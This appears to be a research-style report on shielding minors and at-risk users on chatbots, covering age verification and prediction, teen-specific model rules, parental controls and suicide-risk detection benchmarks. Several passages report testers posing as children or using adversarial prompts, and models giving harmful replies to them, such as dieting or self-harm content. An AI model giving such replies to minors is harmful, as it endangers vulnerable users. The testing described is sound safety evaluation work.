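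To check an identity document, software reads the birth date from a photo of a passport or driving licence and looks for signs of forgery. It may also compare the portrait with a live selfie to stop a child from using a parent's licence. A genuine document can distinguish a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old, which estimates based on a face or behaviour can't do reliably.

Document checks exclude adults who have no suitable identification, and they create records worth stealing. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord disclosed that attackers might have obtained photos of identity documents from about 70,000 users through a customer-service contractor. Some of those users had sent the photos to appeal a decision about their age.

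Age-assurance vendors may keep more data about users than they need. The Australian Government says it commissioned a trial of more than 60 age-assurance technologies from 48 vendors. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part A* concluded that age assurance can be private and effective, but found some vendors building tools that would let regulators, police or coroners retrace how individuals had verified their age. No guidance called for this, and the vendors seemed to be guessing what regulators would eventually want.

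Cryptographic proofs avoid most of this exposure. A body that already knows a person's age, such as a government agency or a bank, puts a digitally signed credential on the person's phone. When a chatbot's operator requests proof that the user is an adult, the phone computes a proof that the credential is genuine and that the birth date in it is early enough. The operator's software checks the proof against the issuer's public key, a published number that anyone can use to verify the issuer's signature. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof because it reveals only that the statement being proved is true. In a well-designed system, the issuer doesn't learn which chatbot the person used, and the operators of two chatbots can't compare proofs to recognise the same person.

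Google released software for such proofs in 2025, and the European Commission published a design for an age-checking app the same year. In simpler systems, a company checks someone's age once and issues a token that the person can show to other services. Yoti, a British company in the Australian trial, offers these tokens. One Click Group, another participant, ties encrypted tokens to the user's device and keeps no data on its servers.

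A proof of age is only as reliable as the age check used to issue the credential, and it establishes the age of the credential's owner, who may not be the person typing. If a parent unlocks a phone and hands it to a 12-year-old, the child can pass as an adult despite the cryptography.

### How ChatGPT predicts age

Age prediction uses behaviour and account data to estimate whether a user is a minor. OpenAI announced such a system in September 2025 and began using it on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. The European Union was due to follow some weeks later.

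OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) names four signals: the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is typically active, and patterns of use over time. The company's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics the user talks about. Each signal is weak on its own. An adult may ask about algebra to help her son with homework, and many teenagers are awake at two in the morning. The model therefore combines the signals into one estimate. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how it weighs them or what threshold it applies.

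An age estimate can override the birth date a user gave. A new estimate may also move an account to the teen version after months on the adult one. OpenAI says it defaults to "a safer experience" when it isn't confident about someone's age or has incomplete information.

OpenAI said the system can take up to two weeks to make a prediction, according to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026). Until then, this default gives new users some added content protections, but weaker ones than in ChatGPT for Teens.

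An adult whose account has moved to the teen version gets an email and a prompt to verify their age. Persona, an identity-verification company, runs the check, which is also available in the account settings. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government document or both. The document must show the user's full name, birth date and photo, but the user may cover the identity number. If Persona confirms that the user is 18 or older, ChatGPT removes the teen protections and OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account.

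Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days, and OpenAI says it never receives either. OpenAI does receive a birth date or an estimated age, which is more than the yes-or-no answer that TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* described during the rollout.

TechRadar reported that more than a few adult subscribers had ended up in the teen version. One user threatened to cancel if OpenAI asked for a selfie. These complaints show that errors happen, but not how often. They also show that some adults would rather accept the restrictions or leave than send a selfie.

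### How often the prediction is wrong

The only public error rate comes from a leak. OpenAI's system at times classified about 12% of minors as adults, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. The report also put the number of under-18 users at about 100 million a week. If both figures were right, the system would have treated about 12 million minors as adults in a typical week. The figures came out because OpenAI was planning an adult mode with erotic chats, which it postponed indefinitely in March 2026.

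The system may have improved since then. The 12% error rate also means little without the share of adults whom the system wrongly restricts, because OpenAI could cut the 12% to zero by classifying everyone as a minor.

Testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute tried to trigger the system with several accounts they had registered as belonging to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 different prompts in more than 160 chats, both during and after school hours. They wrote about puberty, locker combinations, summer camps and middle-school homework, and eventually said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this age in its replies, but the accounts stayed in the adult version.

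The test shows that an account can stay in the adult version through a week of childlike messages, and that repeatedly stating an age of 13 may not move it right away. The system might still have worked later, because OpenAI says a prediction can take two weeks and the test ran for only one. The test also can't yield an error rate for real teenagers, because it used only a handful of accounts, run by adults in the San Francisco area. The institute's Geoffrey Fowler (2026) argues in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that a week is too long and that OpenAI should identify teenagers much faster or check ages more strictly before giving anyone access.

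OpenAI replied that it deliberately relies on several signals instead of accepting a stated age. One reason to do so is that someone who types "I'm 13" may be joking, writing a story or pasting in a child's message. But ignoring a true statement leaves a 13-year-old without the protections meant for her, which is worse than asking an adult for an unnecessary selfie check. An operator could apply the teen protections as soon as a user states such an age and lift them if later evidence suggests the user is an adult.

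Any operator that predicts age has to decide where to set the threshold for treating a user as a minor. Consider a hypothetical chatbot with 100 million accounts, 15 million of which belong to minors. Sensitivity is the share of minors the system correctly flags, and specificity is the share of adults it correctly leaves unflagged.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Minors treated as adults | Adults restricted | Share of flagged accounts that belong to minors |
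|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 90% | 95% | 1.5 million | 4.25 million | 76% |
| Lower | 97% | 85% | 0.45 million | 12.75 million | 53% |

Lowering the threshold protects another 1.05 million minors and restricts another 8.5 million adults, or about eight adults for each extra minor. Whether this is worthwhile depends largely on the appeals process. The lower threshold looks sensible if nearly all wrongly restricted adults can restore their access in two minutes, but much worse if millions of them refuse to send a selfie or live where the check isn't available.

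Appeals also let some minors return to the adult version. At the higher threshold, the system flags 13.5 million minors. If one in ten of them tried the selfie check and 5% of those passed, 67,500 would regain access. In a product that worked like ChatGPT, the system would then stop predicting their age.

### How accurate facial age estimation is

Facial age estimation gives an age without identifying the person, and the software can work without storing the photo. The best public measurements come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests algorithms that companies submit voluntarily. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) initially covered six algorithms and used about eleven million photos from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. NIST has since added many more algorithms.

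The accuracy of age-estimation algorithms varies widely. In the August 2025 update, an algorithm from Cognitec was off by 2.4 years on average when it estimated the ages of 18- to 24-year-olds from arrest photos. Another company's algorithm was off by 7.5 years on the same photos.

Even an average error of two and a half years is large when the cut-off is 18. If estimates are too high as often as they are too low, an operator that accepts everyone estimated to be 18 or older will turn away about half of people who have just turned 18. It will also let in many 16- and 17-year-olds.

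Shops that sell alcohol often handle this problem by asking anyone who looks under 25 for identification. NIST's Challenge 25 test applies the same rule to software, measuring how often it estimates that 14- to 17-year-olds are over 25. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that in May 2026 the best algorithm, from Dermalog, made this mistake in 1.7% of cases, plus or minus one percentage point. In October 2024 the third-best algorithm had an error rate of 7.2%.

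An operator that uses a threshold of 25 has to send most adults aged 18 to 24 to another check, usually of an identity document. This matters for chatbots because many people in their early twenties use them. OpenAI's help page doesn't state what estimated age a user needs to pass the selfie check.

Hanaoka and colleagues warn that average error is the wrong measure for an age gate because it doesn't show how many people the software takes for much older than they are. In results from February 2026, for example, an algorithm from the company ROC had one of the ten lowest average errors for nearly every demographic group, Biometric Update reported. But in a test of whether software can pick out 13- to 16-year-olds, it ranked 25th at keeping out people aged 17 to 22.

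Age estimation is also weak at the lower end of adolescence. In October 2024, Yoti's algorithm had the lowest average error for children aged 13 to 16, at 1.88 years, but it placed only 57% of them in the right age bracket, according to figures published by Biometric Update. It also placed 8.3% of children aged 8 to 12 in the bracket above their own. An operator trying to keep under-13s out and give teenagers a restricted version would make many mistakes with a tool like this.

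Photo quality can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. In the Challenge 25 test, Yoti's algorithm had an error rate of 7.2% on well-lit photos from immigration offices and 19% on poorer photos from border crossings. A selfie taken in a dark bedroom may be of even lower quality. NIST doesn't test the algorithms against makeup, disguises or pictures of other people held up to the camera, all of which a 15-year-old might use to pass as an adult.

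Hanaoka and colleagues found that sex and region of birth strongly influence the accuracy of age estimation, and that no algorithm is best for every group. ROC's algorithm had the lowest average error recorded for women from South Asia, at 2.5 years, and for women from West Africa, at 2.9 years. An algorithm from Entrust wrongly judged 6.0% of women and girls and 12.8% of men and boys to be below an age threshold they had passed. These rates were among the lowest NIST had recorded.

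Australia's trial reported more favourable results, finding that systems performed "broadly consistently" across demographic groups, with no substantial difference for Indigenous Australians. But the volume on estimation, the Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part D*, notes that Indigenous people remain underrepresented and that accuracy varies in poor conditions. A Guardian analysis of the trial's data cast doubt on its statement about bias, Biometric Update reported, and Australia's online safety regulator told the outlet that the tools still needed training on 13- to 15-year-olds and on the country's range of ethnicities. NIST's evidence on bias deserves more weight because NIST tests many algorithms on very large sets of photos and publishes the errors for each group.

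### What other large operators do

Google began estimating the ages of its American users in 2025, using signals such as their searches and the kinds of videos they watch on YouTube. Adults it mistakes for minors can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document. YouTube's system wrongly flagged "countless accounts owned by adults", according to Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026). Google has an advantage over a company that offers only a chatbot, because many Google accounts have years of history.

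Meta also predicts ages on its social networks, and adults have complained about errors on Instagram too. In Australia, where the law bars under-16s from social media, the company blocked more than 750,000 accounts as underage, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. That figure doesn't show how many of the accounts belonged to adults, or how many children Meta missed.

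Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025. To identify minors, it combined its own age-prediction model with checks by Persona. An adult misclassified as a minor loses the product's main feature, so a fast appeal matters more than it does for ChatGPT.

Anthropic restricted Claude to adults. In December 2025 the company said that it required users to confirm they were 18 or over, used classifiers to flag conversations in which someone claimed to be younger, and disabled accounts once a review confirmed that they belonged to minors. It was also developing a classifier to detect subtler signs that a user was a minor. Unlike OpenAI's system, Anthropic's treats a single statement of age as enough reason to investigate. But a teenager who loses an account this way can open another and avoid mentioning their age.

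### Protecting everyone by default

An operator can give every user the protections meant for minors, without identifying which users are minors or asking anyone for a selfie or passport. In the example above, this would protect all 15 million minors but also restrict all 85 million adults.

Operators can apply different rules to different safeguards. Refusing to give instructions for self-harm deprives adults of little, so a company can refuse everyone. Many adults want sexual role play, but few people think a 13-year-old should have it, so the company could switch it off by default and require proof of age only from users who ask for it.

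This would considerably reduce the need to find out users' ages. If 5 million of the 85 million adults wanted the restricted feature, only those 5 million would need an age check, and the operator wouldn't have to infer anyone else's age from their habits. Undetected minors would also still have the most important protections, because the adult version would include them. The approach works less well for features that suit most adults but may harm some teenagers, such as memory and unlimited session length. Adults use these every day, so if they were off by default, far more people would need an age check.

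### Shared devices, logged-out use and false accounts

Every method that assigns an age to an account depends on only one person using it. A family may share a tablet that stays logged in to the mother's account. Her son's homework questions then mix with her questions about mortgages, and the system may classify the account as an adult's or move it to the teen version. If it moves the account, the mother has to verify her age. OpenAI then stops predicting the account's age, so her son can use the adult version undetected. Operators could reduce this risk by offering separate profiles on one account, as video streaming services do, or by checking the user's age again before unlocking the riskiest features.

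People who use a chatbot without logging in have no account history, and a few messages are weak evidence of age. An operator can apply the teen protections to all logged-out users, which is simple and gives adults a reason to log in. It can instead require an account, but then it collects data about people who only wanted a quick answer.

A teenager whom ChatGPT has moved to the teen version can also register a new account with a false birth date, and may then have up to two weeks before the system predicts their age. An operator could link the new account to the old one through a phone number or device, but this means tracking people across accounts, and matching by device would also link the accounts of siblings who share one.

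Children under 13 are even harder to identify. ChatGPT's terms bar them, but a survey by the Youth AI Safety Institute found that 67% of Americans aged 9 to 17 had used a chatbot, and ChatGPT was the one they named most often. OpenAI describes its age prediction as a test of whether someone is under 18, so it can place a 10-year-old who lies about her age in a version designed for teenagers, but it can't detect that she is too young to use ChatGPT.

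## What the product does differently for minors

Once an operator decides that an account belongs to a minor, it can change how the model replies, which features the account offers and what a parent can control. OpenAI has published its rules for teenagers in some detail, and since August 2026 it has also published scores for how well its models follow them.

### Why adolescents get different rules

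In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. The company calls these principles "grounded in developmental science", but its announcement, *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), names no studies. The only outside authority it quotes is the American Psychological Association (APA), which reviewed an early draft. Arthur Evans, the APA's chief executive, wrote that AI tools might benefit young people who also get the human contact they need to develop, and asked developers to be more protective of younger users.

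Research on adolescence supports some extra caution. In 2005 the psychologists Margo Gardner and Laurence Steinberg had 306 people play a driving game in which they chose how long to keep going after a traffic light turned yellow. Some played alone and others with two people their own age. Players took more risks in company, and the effect was larger for 13- to 22-year-olds than for adults of 24 and over. In 2019 Grace Icenogle and colleagues reported that, among more than 5,000 people in 11 countries, reasoning and memory reached adult levels at about 16, but self-restraint was still developing after 18. A 16-year-old may therefore understand the dangers of a viral stunt as well as an adult does and still be more likely to try it.

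The case for special rules on dieting is more direct, because eating disorders often begin in adolescence. Marco Solmi and colleagues pooled 192 studies of mental disorders in 2022 and found that eating disorders most often began at 15 or 16.

None of this research involved chatbots. A companion chatbot that urges a teenager to take risks might have the same effect as the peers in the driving game, or a weaker one because no friend is watching. The studies also describe averages, and they give little reason to think that people change abruptly at 18, a cut-off that comes more from law than from psychology. OpenAI's principles put 13- and 17-year-olds in one group, although Evans wanted more protection for younger users.

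### How the under-18 principles change the replies

The principles commit OpenAI to putting teenagers' safety first even when this conflicts with other goals, encouraging offline relationships and support, neither condescending to teenagers nor treating them as adults, and setting clear expectations. ChatGPT has to take extra care with self-harm, romantic or sexual role-play, explicit content, dangerous activities and drugs, body image and disordered eating, and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret.

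An adult who asks how to lose five kilos before the summer might get a daily calorie target and a weekly plan. For a 15-year-old, the principles point towards an answer about regular meals, sleep and exercise, with a suggestion to talk to a doctor or parent before trying to lose weight. ChatGPT should leave out fasting schedules and severe calorie limits, but a flat refusal would be condescending and might send the teenager to a website that offers them. CW Pakistan describes a similar case from the rules, in which a teenager wants a "manly" look or a "comic book" physique and ChatGPT has to steer him away from steroids and extreme bulking.

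A 14-year-old might ask ChatGPT for a short story for English class in which a soldier kills a prisoner. Teenagers read about such things at school, so ChatGPT can write the story if it leaves out the gore. ChatGPT should respond differently if the student asks it to play the soldier while he plays the prisoner, because a role-play has no fixed ending and the student takes part in it instead of reading about someone else.

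The same distinction applies to romance. ChatGPT can help a teenager write a love poem to a classmate, but it isn't allowed to play her boyfriend, even if she calls it fiction. OpenAI tightened this rule in August 2026 and says ChatGPT should not use romantic language with under-18s, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. If a teenager writes that she missed the chatbot over the weekend, replying "I missed you too" would break the rule.

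ChatGPT can generally give minors information about alcohol, vaping and other age-restricted goods, but not practical help. It can tell a 16-year-old what alcohol does to the liver, but it shouldn't tell him how to buy alcohol without identification or help him hide his drinking from his parents. It shouldn't give instructions for self-harm to users of any age, so the main difference for teenagers is how strongly it encourages them to turn to a parent, teacher, counsellor or other trusted person.

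OpenAI trains its models to follow these rules when it knows or predicts that a user is under 18. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document OpenAI published with the model in September, says the company included new teen-safety training in post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on text. OpenAI expected this to make the model apply the rules more consistently.

Other operators can reuse part of this work. In March 2026 OpenAI released six policies for protecting teens, written for gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard model that anyone can download. A developer gives the model a written policy and a piece of text, and it judges whether the text breaks the policy. The developer can change a rule by editing the policy, without retraining the model. The six policies cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous challenges, romantic or violent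 role-play, and age-restricted goods.

Those policies deal mostly with what a message contains, so they may miss a chatbot that gradually becomes a lonely teenager's only confidant without writing anything explicit. The child-safety group everyone.AI helped OpenAI with the policies and then drafted its own on exclusivity and over-reliance, according to OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). OpenAI calls its policies a starting point and advises developers to combine them with other safeguards.

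### What ChatGPT for Teens adds

ChatGPT for Teens, launched on 18 August 2026, combines the rules for the model with product features, many of which concern homework. Study mode responds to a maths problem with guiding questions and steps instead of a finished solution. If a teenager seems to be looking for a shortcut on an assignment, a reminder directs them to study mode. Teenagers or parents can also set study hours, during which study mode is on by default.

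OpenAI reports "promising gains in student performance" from an early evaluation of tools like study mode, but its announcement includes no figures. The company also cites broader research showing that students remember more when they recall and explain material than when they only reread it. This research supports the design, but students who just want an answer may use another chatbot.

Quiet hours make ChatGPT unavailable to teenagers at set times. A reminder to take a break appears after 90 minutes of use within three hours, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). Other reminders tell teenagers that ChatGPT is an AI and warn them against uploading private or sensitive images.

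The break reminder is a weak limit because a teenager who sees it can carry on. A teenager who used ChatGPT for 80 minutes in every three hours could also spend more than five hours on it between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. without seeing a reminder. In California, Adam's Law will require stricter default time limits from July 2027. OpenAI will also have to change memory there. TechRepublic notes that linked parents can manage saved memories today, so a parent who objects to memory has to change the setting. Under the new law, memory will be off unless a parent chooses to allow it.

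### What other companies allow

Character.AI made the most drastic change among the large companion services when it ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025, after first limiting them to two hours a day. It then offered teenagers Stories, guided fiction in which they choose what happens next. Stories keeps the characters but removes the private, unlimited conversation in which most of the alleged harm took place.

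A test published two months earlier suggests why filters alone hadn't satisfied critics. Adults working with two campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, posed as children on Character.AI for 50 hours. They counted 669 harmful interactions, or about one every five minutes, and the largest category was grooming and sexual exploitation. The groups decided what counted as harmful, and their testers knew what they were looking for. An ordinary child might have come across fewer such interactions, but an operator has to plan for children who test the chatbot's limits.

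Meta has repeatedly changed its rules for minors. In August 2025 Reuters revealed that an internal document had allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta removed those passages and announced temporary measures. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* describes Meta's plans to train its models to avoid sexual flirtation and descriptions of self-harm with minors, and to keep minors away from custom chatbots that other users had designed for sexual role-play. In January 2026 Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to all its AI characters while it built a new version, though they could still use its general assistant. In August 2026 a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its protections for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, including those that involve chatbots.

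Google accepts younger children than OpenAI does. In 2025 it began offering Gemini to under-13s whose parents manage their accounts through its Family Link service, and parents can switch it off. Common Sense Media rated both the under-13 and the teenage versions "high risk" that September because they seemed to be the adult product with some safety features added. The advantage of Google's approach is that a 10-year-old with a supervised account doesn't need to lie about her age, so Google can apply rules meant for a child.

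Anthropic admits only adults, so it doesn't need a teenage version of Claude. But a 16-year-old who lies about her age and avoids detection gets the adult product, with no linked parent account or quiet hours. Excluding minors protects them only if the operator finds most of them and those it removes don't move to a service with weaker protections.

### Whether the rules hold in tests

When OpenAI published its under-18 principles, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, objected that stated intentions mean little unless someone measures how the models behave, according to ContentGrip's *OpenAI just added rules for how ChatGPT talks to teens*. Eight months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reported the company's first scores for how well its models' replies met its standards for teenagers. The test used difficult examples from real conversations, including attempts to get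 around the rules. GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT.

| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant (June version) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges | 72.5% | 86.5% | 85.7% |
| Sexual content | 96.2% | 97.1% | 98.4% |
| Eating disorders | 63.5% | 80.8% | 81.0% |
| Emotional reliance | 93.7% | 92.1% | 92.7% |
| Self-harm | 97.7% | 98.7% | 97.7% |
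| Gore | 83.2% | 87.2% | 86.7% |

Even the better models broke the rules in about one in five of the eating-disorder cases. Deciding when a question about food becomes dangerous is probably harder than recognising a request for sexually explicit content. OpenAI warns that the scores don't show how often failures occur in ordinary use, because it deliberately chose hard cases.

The document doesn't give the number of test cases. It reports no statistically significant differences between the new models and the GPT-5.5 versions, but the 17-percentage-point improvement in the eating-disorder category would normally be significant with more than about 50 independent cases per model. So either the test sets were very small or the statement wasn't meant to cover every category.

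GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, with the largest gains in eating disorders and age-restricted goods and challenges. The smaller GPT-6 Luna scored higher than its predecessor in five categories and lower in self-harm, though OpenAI found that the drop wasn't statistically significant. These results suggest that the added training helped, but OpenAI wrote the rules, chose the cases and graded the answers itself.

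In August 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent 60 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs to OpenAI's model 20 times each, and judged 53% of the 1,200 replies harmful. Those replies came through OpenAI's interface for developers, so they show how the model behaved without the full set of ChatGPT's safeguards. The group had also talked to ChatGPT through accounts registered to 13-year-olds, which gives a baseline from before ChatGPT had a separate version for teenagers.

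Geoffrey Fowler of the Youth AI Safety Institute called ChatGPT for Teens unsafe after the institute's 4,000-prompt test. His conclusion is compatible with OpenAI's scores. If a model fails one in five hard questions about eating disorders, testers who ask many such questions will find plenty of failures. Neither test shows how often a typical 14-year-old would receive a harmful reply. To estimate that, researchers would need a random sample of teenagers' real conversations, which only the operator has.

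Academic benchmarks make it easier to compare companies because anyone can run the same standard test questions on several models. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and colleagues, 2025) used 200 adversarial prompts for two age groups, 7 to 12 and 13 to 17, and found critical safety deficiencies among models that included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Companies have since replaced their mid-2025 models, so the findings about how to protect children are now more useful than the rankings.

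A model protects children much better when the conversation shows that the user is a child. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) tested models with realistic questions from children aged 7 to 11. Hints that the speaker was a child raised scores by 8.6% to 46.8%, and stating the age raised them by a further 9.9% to 30.4%. An operator that detects a minor but doesn't pass this on to the model therefore loses much of this benefit. In longer simulated conversations, quality fell by as much as 0.959 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Another language model graded the answers, so the scores depend partly on how well its grading reflected children's needs.

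A chatbot's safety for minors also depends on the operator's instructions. *MinorBench* (Khoo, Chua and Shong, 2025), a paper from Singapore's government technology agency, drew on a middle-school chatbot that some students had misused. The researchers tested six models under different system prompts, using questions that a children's chatbot should refuse, and refusal rates varied substantially. A school therefore can't assume that a well-known model will be safe for 12-year-olds whatever instructions the school writes.

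*MinorBench* measures the ability to refuse, but An, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CR4T* that refusals can end a conversation just when an adolescent needs guidance. Their system first checks a model's answer for risk. If the answer is unsafe or merely refuses, a second step rewrites it to remove the dangerous content, address the harmless part of the request and add suitable guidance. For the 15-year-old who wants to lose weight, it might replace "I can't help with that" with advice on eating regularly and who to ask for help, which would score lower than the refusal on a benchmark that rewarded only refusals.

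More engaging models may be less suitable for children. *SproutBench* (Xing, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 47 models with 1,283 prompts on risks from early childhood to age 18. Models that scored higher for interactivity tended to score lower for age-appropriateness, with a moderate correlation of −0.48. This doesn't prove that making one model less interactive would make it safer, but it does suggest that operators should test interactivity and age-appropriateness together, since a change that keeps teenagers talking could undo some of the protection.

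### What parental controls can and can't do

To use ChatGPT's parental controls, a parent and a teenager must both agree to link their accounts. The parent can then set quiet hours and study hours, and manage features such as voice mode, image generation, group chats and memory. Parents can't read the conversations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens*, though OpenAI may alert them in an emergency.

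OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many families have linked their accounts, but figures from Snapchat suggest the share could be small. In January 2024 its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told the US Senate that about 20 million American teenagers used the app and that about 400,000 of them, or 2%, had linked their accounts to a parent's. Parents won't think of supervising a teenager's chatbot use unless they know about it, and in Pew's survey many didn't. Those who do link accounts may also be the ones who already talk to their children about technology, so the controls probably reach the least supervised teenagers last. Protections that apply without a parent, such as the limits on role-play, matter more for those teenagers.

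Linking accounts also leaves gaps. In October 2025 Fowler, then a columnist at The Washington Post, got around the controls within minutes by logging out and creating a new account on the same computer. OpenAI has since introduced age prediction, which may eventually catch such an account. A teenager can also unlink the accounts, though OpenAI then notifies the parent, and the parent's settings don't apply to other companies' chatbots.

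Parents can weaken protection as well as strengthen it. When ChatGPT's parental controls launched in 2025, parents could turn off the filters for graphic content, viral challenges, sexual or violent role-play and extreme beauty ideals, but teenagers could not, according to BetaNews' *OpenAI introduces parental controls for ChatGPT*. This lets a family adjust the rules for a mature 17-year-old, but it also lets a careless parent remove safeguards that a 13-year-old needs.

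These measures depend on the parent being on the child's side. In American child-protection records, parents are the perpetrators in most confirmed cases of abuse and neglect. A 15-year-old whose father hits her might use ChatGPT at night to work out whom to tell. Her father can't read her chats through the parental controls, but he can use them to block access during those hours. She can unlink her account, but he will be notified, which may put her in danger. She also may not have freely agreed to link it.

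The principles leave some room to help her. They discourage ChatGPT from keeping secrets about unsafe behaviour, but hiding a call to a child-abuse helpline from a violent parent is a way of seeking safety. OpenAI's list of trusted people includes teachers and counsellors as well as parents, so ChatGPT can suggest a school counsellor instead of telling her to talk to her father. A model that recommended talking to a parent without considering what she had written about home could make things worse.

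Stricter checks on parental consent would create a similar problem. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such policies, OpenAI's privacy policy requires users aged 13 to 17 to have a parent's permission but doesn't explain how the company confirms it. If OpenAI verified permission before letting any teenager in, more parents would know about the parental controls and might use them. But a teenager with an abusive or absent parent could lose access, or enter a false birth date and end up in the adult version.

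## Recognising that a user is in crisis

A user's risk of suicide can change within an evening. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, point out that people can move towards a crisis and back towards stability in a single conversation. An operator therefore has to keep checking for signs of risk, whereas it can estimate a user's age once and rely on the result for months. Its systems can examine a single message, a whole conversation or several conversations.

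### How earlier messages change a request

Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to find a new home for his dog. People ask this when they move abroad or develop an allergy, and nothing in this message alone would lead a classifier to flag it. But if he wrote an hour earlier that his family would be better off without him, he may be settling his affairs before a suicide attempt. Giving away pets and valued possessions is a well-known warning sign. A system that reads the whole conversation can connect the two messages.

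Now suppose he wrote about his family on Sunday, closed the chat and asked about the dog in a new one on Wednesday. Nothing in the second conversation is alarming on its own, so the system can recognise the danger only if the operator has kept some record of the first.

Context can also prevent a false alarm. If the man had mentioned a new job overseas, the question about the dog would probably be harmless. But reading more context takes more computing, and linking conversations means storing sensitive information about people's mental health.

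### Detecting risk in a single message

Some users state the danger outright. The Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a standard clinical tool, ranks suicidal thoughts from a wish to be dead up to a specific plan that the person intends to carry out. "I wish I were dead" belongs near the bottom and "I've picked the day" near the top.

Many users only hint at suicidal thoughts. According to a psychological theory that Saltz and Leibowicz describe, people can come to want to die when they feel both that they are a burden and that they don't belong. "Everyone would manage fine without me" can therefore be a more serious sign than "this exam is killing me", but a filter that looked for violent words would miss the first and flag the second. Slang such as "unalive" also makes detection harder.

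In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested a crisis filter made by Verily, the health technology company that employs most of them. They compared it with moderation tools from OpenAI and NVIDIA on two sets of clinician-labelled messages, 1,800 written by language models and 794 written by people.

| Filter | Sensitivity, simulated messages | Specificity, simulated messages | Sensitivity, human messages | Specificity, human messages |
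|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | 99.0% | 99.2% | 98.2% | 85.9% |
| OpenAI moderation | 41.9% | 99.9% | 88.2% | 89.9% |
| NVIDIA NeMo | 75.9% | 75.6% | 90.7% | 88.6% |

Verily's filter was nearly perfect on the first set, but that test was fairly easy. The risk was explicit in about 91% of the crisis messages, and the harmless ones were about things like appointments, insurance and lab results. On the human messages, the filter wrongly flagged about one harmless message in seven. OpenAI's tool missed more than half of the simulated crises, partly because the test also counted problems such as abuse, neglect and psychosis, not all of which the tool covers. OpenAI offers the tool to developers, so its score doesn't show how well ChatGPT detects a crisis.

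Even a classifier built for suicide prevention misses more cases when the wording is indirect. Mila, a research institute in Montreal, released such a classifier with ROOST, a nonprofit that develops open-source safety tools. The classifier scored almost perfectly on 1,200 synthetic examples but caught only about 89% of cases in a smaller set with indirect or coded language, according to ROOST's *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail*.

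A detector should also identify the kind of crisis and whether it is still going on. A user who attempted suicide ten years ago needs a different response from one who attempted it last night. *CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025) includes 600 Reddit posts that mental health professionals labelled for seven kinds of crisis, with separate categories for passive and active suicidal thoughts. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 each assigned exactly the right labels to about 82% of the posts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 78%. A majority vote among the three reached 84.5%. Stronger models released since then may do better.

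### Following a whole conversation

*MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026) presents classifiers built by Sword Health, a digital health company. They use the whole conversation so far to classify each new message as safe, a risk of self-harm or a risk of harm to others. Safe messages include those about depression without suicidal thoughts or past trauma without current danger, and metaphors such as "drowning in work". General guard models often flag these messages because they react to the topic.

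To test the classifiers, ten psychologists played patients in conversations with a therapy chatbot, and three others labelled 1,134 of their messages. Only about 42 were unsafe, though a quarter of the conversations contained at least one. With thresholds set to catch 90% of the unsafe messages, the two MindGuard models wrongly flagged 3.1% and 4.1% of the safe ones, compared with 6.6% and 8.4% for the better general guard models. Even the better MindGuard model raised about 34 false alarms for 38 correct ones. These rates are uncertain because there were so few unsafe messages.

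A system can recognise that a conversation is dangerous but do so too late. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a later Sword Health system on simulated conversations. The system identified 92% of the unsafe conversations and correctly did not flag 85% of the safe ones, but it caught only 57% of the messages that psychologists had marked as unsafe. In 55% of the unsafe conversations it raised its first alarm at the same message as the psychologists, and in 21% it was at least two messages late. During that delay, a user could ask about a method and the chatbot could answer.

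Some of this delay reflects uncertainty about when the danger began. When more than one psychologist judged a conversation unsafe, they chose the same starting message in only 61% of cases and differed by more than one message in 25%. The results also depend on how many psychologists must agree. Areias and colleagues counted a conversation as unsafe if at least one psychologist saw a risk. When they required a majority instead, the system's precision for harm to others dropped from 84% to 55%, while its results for self-harm barely changed.

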